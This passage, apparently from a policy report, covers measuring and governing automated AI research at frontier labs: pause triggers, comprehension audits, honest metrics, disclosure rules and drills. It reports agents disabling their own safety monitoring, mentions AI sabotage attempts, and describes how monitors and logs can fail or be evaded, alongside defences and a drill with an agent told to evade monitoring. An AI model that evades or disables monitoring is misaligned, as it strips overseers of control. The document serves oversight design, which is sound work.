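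A company could also expand safety research without slowing capabilities research by taking computing power from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options in an economic model. Early safety research that uses customers' computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research comes within one percentage point of these results. In the model, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety research before anyone knows how well it works does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities. The numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research becomes effective, which nobody has measured. Still, the result supports shifting some computing power to safety as early as stage 2, before the company is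 sure that the alert is real.

### Stopping work that its authors can't explain

Waits and caps slow research whether or not people understand it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would stop particular pieces of work that people don't understand, so they address the fear that people will no longer understand what their company is building.

The auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting soon enough that the contributors don't have time to learn what they hadn't understood. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. As a group, they have to show a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to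 explain the model's behaviour beyond what anyone in the field could.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release and internal use of any system that depends on it. These restrictions stay in place, even during an appeal, until the auditors verify that someone understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

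Unlike every other trigger here, the audits don't require people to agree on how much automation is too much. They would also fit into the four stages, with one failure putting a stage 3 limit on that team's work and several in a quarter possibly triggering a company-wide alert. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, nine random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, so even a small programme would probably detect a serious decline.

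The proposal is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at an AI company that makes understanding a condition for continuing. A team might also explain its work perfectly and still have missed a flaw. The hardest case would be a failure in a component that the whole next model depends on. The rule would then hold up a major release because of one ninety-minute meeting, and the auditors would be under great pressure to accept the answers.

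### Whether a company in a race would honour its triggers

The same pressure applies to every stage that requires a company to give something up. The company may adopt a trigger when the threshold seems far off, but by the time the alert goes off, a competitor may be three months behind.

Anthropic's history supports this objection. In February 2026 it removed its original commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders considered this a broken promise and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth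 anything. The policy has also been easy to change. Anthropic lists four versions between 24 February and 26 May, and another took effect in July.

That conclusion goes too far, since OpenAI later stopped important training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed a model by at least six. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But each company chose the timing and length of its delay, rather than obeying a trigger it had set in advance and would have preferred to ignore. Their behaviour shows that a company in a race will give up some weeks, but an open-ended halt would require more.

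Anthropic's waiting period fits the same pattern. The company, acting alone, chose a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its competitors do. He may be right ethically, but a scheme that depends on companies doing this will probably fail at stage 4.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If that advantage lasts, it answers the competitive argument about China, but it doesn't help an American company that fears its American competitors. Those companies would need a law or an agreement that binds them all, such as the common limits Pachocki has proposed. Meanwhile, a company could promise to halt at stage 4 on the condition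 that its main competitors accept the same rule. The company would risk less by keeping such a promise, which makes the promise easier to believe, but a refusal by any one of those competitors would cancel it.

A company can also make its own triggers harder to ignore. It could publish the four stages before any alert is open, and require anyone who overrules stage 3 to sign a statement of reasons that goes to the board and outside evaluators within a week. A determined chief executive could still continue, but the company couldn't do so by default or in secret.

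The early stages take little courage. A company that broke its promise at stage 4 would still have checked the alert, had someone independent confirm it, and begun its slowest safeguards months earlier than it otherwise would have. If it had also told its evaluators or the government, they would know the threshold was approaching while there was still time to intervene.

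## Keeping the readings honest

The four-stage response works only if the readings are still accurate when an alert goes off, perhaps a year or two after the company set up its measurements. By then researchers will have changed their tools, the measuring team will have revised its methods, and everyone will know which readings cause trouble for whose project. These faults are easy to overlook, because a reading that stays low by mistake looks like good news. (The figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.)

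### Work that leaves the logs

Most indicators of agent use come from software logs, and researchers keep adopting tools that those logs don't cover. OpenAI's figures on agent use are incomplete for this reason. Suppose a company's logs capture 95% of agent use in January but only 75% in June, because a popular new tool bypasses them. If real use grows by 50% in that time, recorded use grows by only 18%.

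If a team's recorded use falls but its computing bill doesn't, some of its use may be missing from the logs. A company can check for this by comparing its logs with the meters on its processors. If the meters show 100 units of internal inference and the logs account for 80, a fifth of the agents' work is missing from every indicator that uses the logs. The lasting remedy is to make a gateway that logs every request the only way for tools to reach the company's models. Researchers who use another company's model would still bypass the gateway, but their own company could find that use in its invoices.

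Records of what people do can mislead in the same way. OpenAI found that posts had declined in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, which is consistent with agents answering more of the questions. The decline would be weak evidence of this if people had started asking elsewhere, but to OpenAI's knowledge the questions had not moved to another channel run by humans.

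### Changes of method

OpenAI's November report used an updated method to compare March and October. The same method was applied to both months, so they are comparable with each other but not necessarily with earlier figures. The September report charted success rates from January to July and showed human interventions separately, so joining the two series would mix two measures.

The figures for agent runtime are just as easy to misread. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In November it reported 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. The denominators may differ, so the apparent growth of 84% may be misleading. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so a reorganisation could change the ratio.

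A broken series usually shows a sudden step on the date of a revision, with no matching step in indicators from other sources. Running both methods for a period shows the size of the step, but the company also has to convert its alert level. Suppose the old method gives 40% and the new one 46% for the same months, a difference of 0.25 in log-odds. Adding that difference to the log-odds of the old alert level, 62%, gives a new level of about 68%. Without this conversion, the alert would come more than a month and a half early at the growth rate used before. If the new method instead gave lower readings by the same amount, the alert would come that much too late, taking up over a quarter of the time for a six-month response.

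Changing the grader also changes the method. Anthropic's automation index, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, depends partly on ratings by Claude. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of work was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A later version of Claude might rate more generously. A company can detect this by keeping a few hundred old tasks with human ratings and having every new grader rate them before it is used for the index.

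### Splitting and relabelling

People have a reason to stay just under any limit that slows them down. Suppose training jobs of more than 1,000 processor-hours need human approval. A team in a hurry can split a job of 1,800 hours into two of 900. If teams do this, there will be an excess of jobs just below the limit. Before the rule, the company might have had 55 jobs a quarter between 900 and 1,000 hours and 50 between 1,000 and 1,100. If it has 100 and 20 afterwards, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because at the old proportions about 63 of those 120 jobs would fall below the limit, give or take five or six. The company can fix this by applying the limit to a project's monthly total instead of to each job.

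Splitting projects into smaller tasks can also distort the unaided share. If a team logs a forty-hour project as ten four-hour tasks, the project disappears from the group of long tasks that the company most needs to watch. Auditors can catch this by asking what larger piece of work each sampled task belonged to.

Relabelling is harder to spot because the labels are often a matter of opinion. EconoTimes reports that contributions OpenAI classified as safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September. OpenAI connected the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, and it called the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort. These causes are plausible, but a company would see a similar rise if its staff had merely renamed their projects. To tell the difference, the company can compare the figures with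 its staffing records and have someone outside the team classify a sample of projects without seeing the team's labels. A shared list of tasks also helps. Epoch AI suggests using its list to classify the logs of AI use directly, which would make the result depend less on what a team calls its work.

Companies should also give people less reason to evade a limit. If a team immediately loses its best model whenever there is an alert, it will soon learn to avoid alerts. The four-stage scheme helps because researchers lose nothing until someone has confirmed the reading.

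### Managers who report on their own success

When OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, and measured its own progress. A research director can be in the same position, and has a reason to report a high figure if their bonus depends on automation. Near the alert level, where a higher figure would bring limits on the newest model, the director also has a reason to report a low one, so the figure is least reliable there.

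Readings may be being manipulated if the reported share levels off just below the alert level, say at 61% when the level is 62%, while spending on agents keeps doubling. To guard against this, the measuring team should report to the risk committee and draw its own audit samples, and nobody's pay should depend on the reading. If the company wants to offer rewards, it can give them to managers whose reports match later audits.

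A whole company can also report selectively. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily, for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies could leave out weak ones. A company can make its reports more credible by naming the indicators and publication dates in advance and by listing as missing any reading it fails to produce. OpenAI has promised to keep tracking signs of recursive self-improvement but gave no date for its next update. Anthropic's figures on how it divides its computing power cover a single week in July, and outsiders can't tell whether that week was typical.

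### Instruments out of the agents' reach

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that internal agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The systems a company measures should not be able to alter the tools that measure them. Agents should have no credentials for the log storage, which should accept new records but block changes to old ones. Two people should approve every change to the monitoring code, even routine ones. The company can also send a known test record through the logs every hour and raise an alarm if it does not arrive.

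Keeping agents away from the instruments is harder when AI is part of the instrument, as in Anthropic's index. Using a separate Claude model as the grader keeps an agent from rating its own work, but the two models may have the same blind spots. A human check can be small. If people rated 200 of the tasks, chosen at random, the typical sampling error on a figure of 26% would be about three percentage points, so the check could reveal a bias much larger than six points.

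Anthropic also relies on software for most of its monitoring. According to IT之家, its after-the-fact checks flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This is a sensible way to find serious cases quickly, but it can't show whether the software ranks cases correctly. Anthropic could test the ranking by having reviewers also read 50 transcripts a week chosen at random from the rest. If they found nothing serious in twelve weeks, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the unread transcripts were serious. Reviewers could still be missing nearly 500 serious transcripts a week, so a small random check is much better at finding a badly broken monitor than at showing that a monitor works well.

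### Who should see the readings

An internal risk team can see every reading on the day it arrives without revealing anything to competitors, and only people inside the company can carry out the first stages of the response fast enough. But the team works for the company that an alert would slow down, and the team's arguments may go unchallenged. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed that the risk was very low.

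Outside evaluators are more independent, and those with employee-like access can inspect the raw data. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Their work would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

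Embedding evaluators should also save time. METR published its review of the February report in May, and its later study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. An evaluator who sees the same readings as the risk team can object the same day. However, the company chooses the evaluators and, as with METR, may control what they publish. It would help to give evaluators a fixed contract that the company can't end because of an unwelcome finding, and a right to take unresolved concerns to the government.

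A government can compare companies and has powers that evaluators lack. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with figures totalled across the industry. They suggest starting with four measures: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of computing power, and the capital share of spending. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to answer honestly, but the public then has to trust officials to understand the figures and act on them.

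Totals protect companies' secrets but can hide a sudden rise at one company. If five companies each have an unaided share of 40% and one jumps to 80%, the average rises to only 48%, which looks like modest progress everywhere. With only two companies, an average wouldn't protect secrets either, because each could work out the other's figure from its own. It would be better for the government to receive each company's figures and publish only the totals.

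In September OpenAI proposed that the law require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and in November it again called on companies to publish indicators. In a post about the September data, an OpenAI employee argued that without publication only a few AI companies would see recursive self-improvement happening, and asked other companies to publish too. Publication lets anyone check the data for inconsistencies, and a company can't stop publishing a series that people follow without them noticing.

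Publication is slow, though, and it may help competitors or attackers. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that the overall share of sabotage attempts a company catches is less sensitive information than a breakdown of which kinds it misses. Another member of OpenAI's team asked readers which of the published graphs did more harm than good. OpenAI says it will balance transparency against security and protecting proprietary information, so without a legal requirement it decides how to strike that balance. A requirement would need common definitions, or companies would keep publishing figures as hard to compare as Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46%.

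No single audience is enough, but they don't all need the same detail at the same time. One possible division is:

| Audience | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk team | Every reading, with the raw data | The same day |
| Embedded evaluators | The same, with the right to draw their own samples | The same day |
| Government | The company's own figures for its main indicators, and every alert that reaches stage 2 | Quarterly, and within 72 hours for alerts |
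| Public | A fixed list of overall figures, all changes of method, and the number and outcome of alerts | Every six months, on dates announced in advance |

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models but not the pace of research. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so developers need not report a doubling in research speed by itself.

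New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline does little for early warning because it applies only to incidents, and agents' unaided share can reach 62% and trigger an alert without anything having gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules. But auditors who check a company against its own framework can't make it measure something the framework leaves out, and yearly audits are too infrequent when a company may have only six months to respond.

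The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for early warning. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists automating AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when identifying risks. It also asks them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, but companies define those tiers themselves. The AI Act's duties also centre on models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model kept for internal research.

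None of the four requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, or how fast that research is going. Toner and colleagues noted this gap in the first transparency laws, before Illinois passed its own, and said the available data depended on "patchy, voluntary releases". California's regular summary would be a good place to add these figures, since it is confidential and already covers internal use.

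### Drills

Simulated onsets test only the alarm rules. A drill also tests the data systems and the people who have to respond. In a drill, the company injects a known change into its live data without telling the staff on duty, then records how long the alert takes to go off and how long the staff take to complete each stage of the response.

One person, the controller, writes down the size and date of the change beforehand and gives a sealed copy to the outside evaluators. The injected records carry a hidden tag so that the controller can remove them later, and agents must not be able to read the tag. The controller also watches an untouched copy of the data and stops the drill if the real readings reach an alert level. Nobody else learns that the alert was a drill until they have finished the stage under test, because otherwise people would start waiting for that announcement before acting.

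| How often | Injected change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | A known test session through every tool that researchers use | All the sessions appear in the logs within a day |
| Monthly | Fifty finished tasks with known outcomes, mixed into the classifier's work | Its error rate stays close to the last audited value |
| Every three months | A sudden large rise in the unaided share | The alert goes off at the next reading, and stage 1 ends within ten working days |
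| Yearly | Growth at twice the forecast rate | The alert goes off by the third monthly reading, and stages 1 and 2 end within five weeks |
| Yearly | An agent in an isolated copy of the research systems, with instructions to evade monitoring | The monitors catch it, and the log shows both the attempts and the detections |

Once a year, the company should also practise stage 3 by withdrawing the newest model from one team for a day.

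Suppose the sudden rise sets off its alert on time, but the indicator's owner is on holiday and the deputy has no access to the logs. Stage 1 takes four weeks instead of two. The company continues the drill into stage 2, which takes five weeks instead of three, so the whole response is about a month slower than planned. With the earlier threshold of 80%, a response of seven months instead of six lowers the alert level from 62% to 58%. The company should use the lower level until a repeat drill confirms that it has fixed the delays.

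Four such drills a year are too few to establish how reliable the system is. Even if all four succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 47%. But a single drill can reveal a specific problem, such as the deputy being unable to open the logs.
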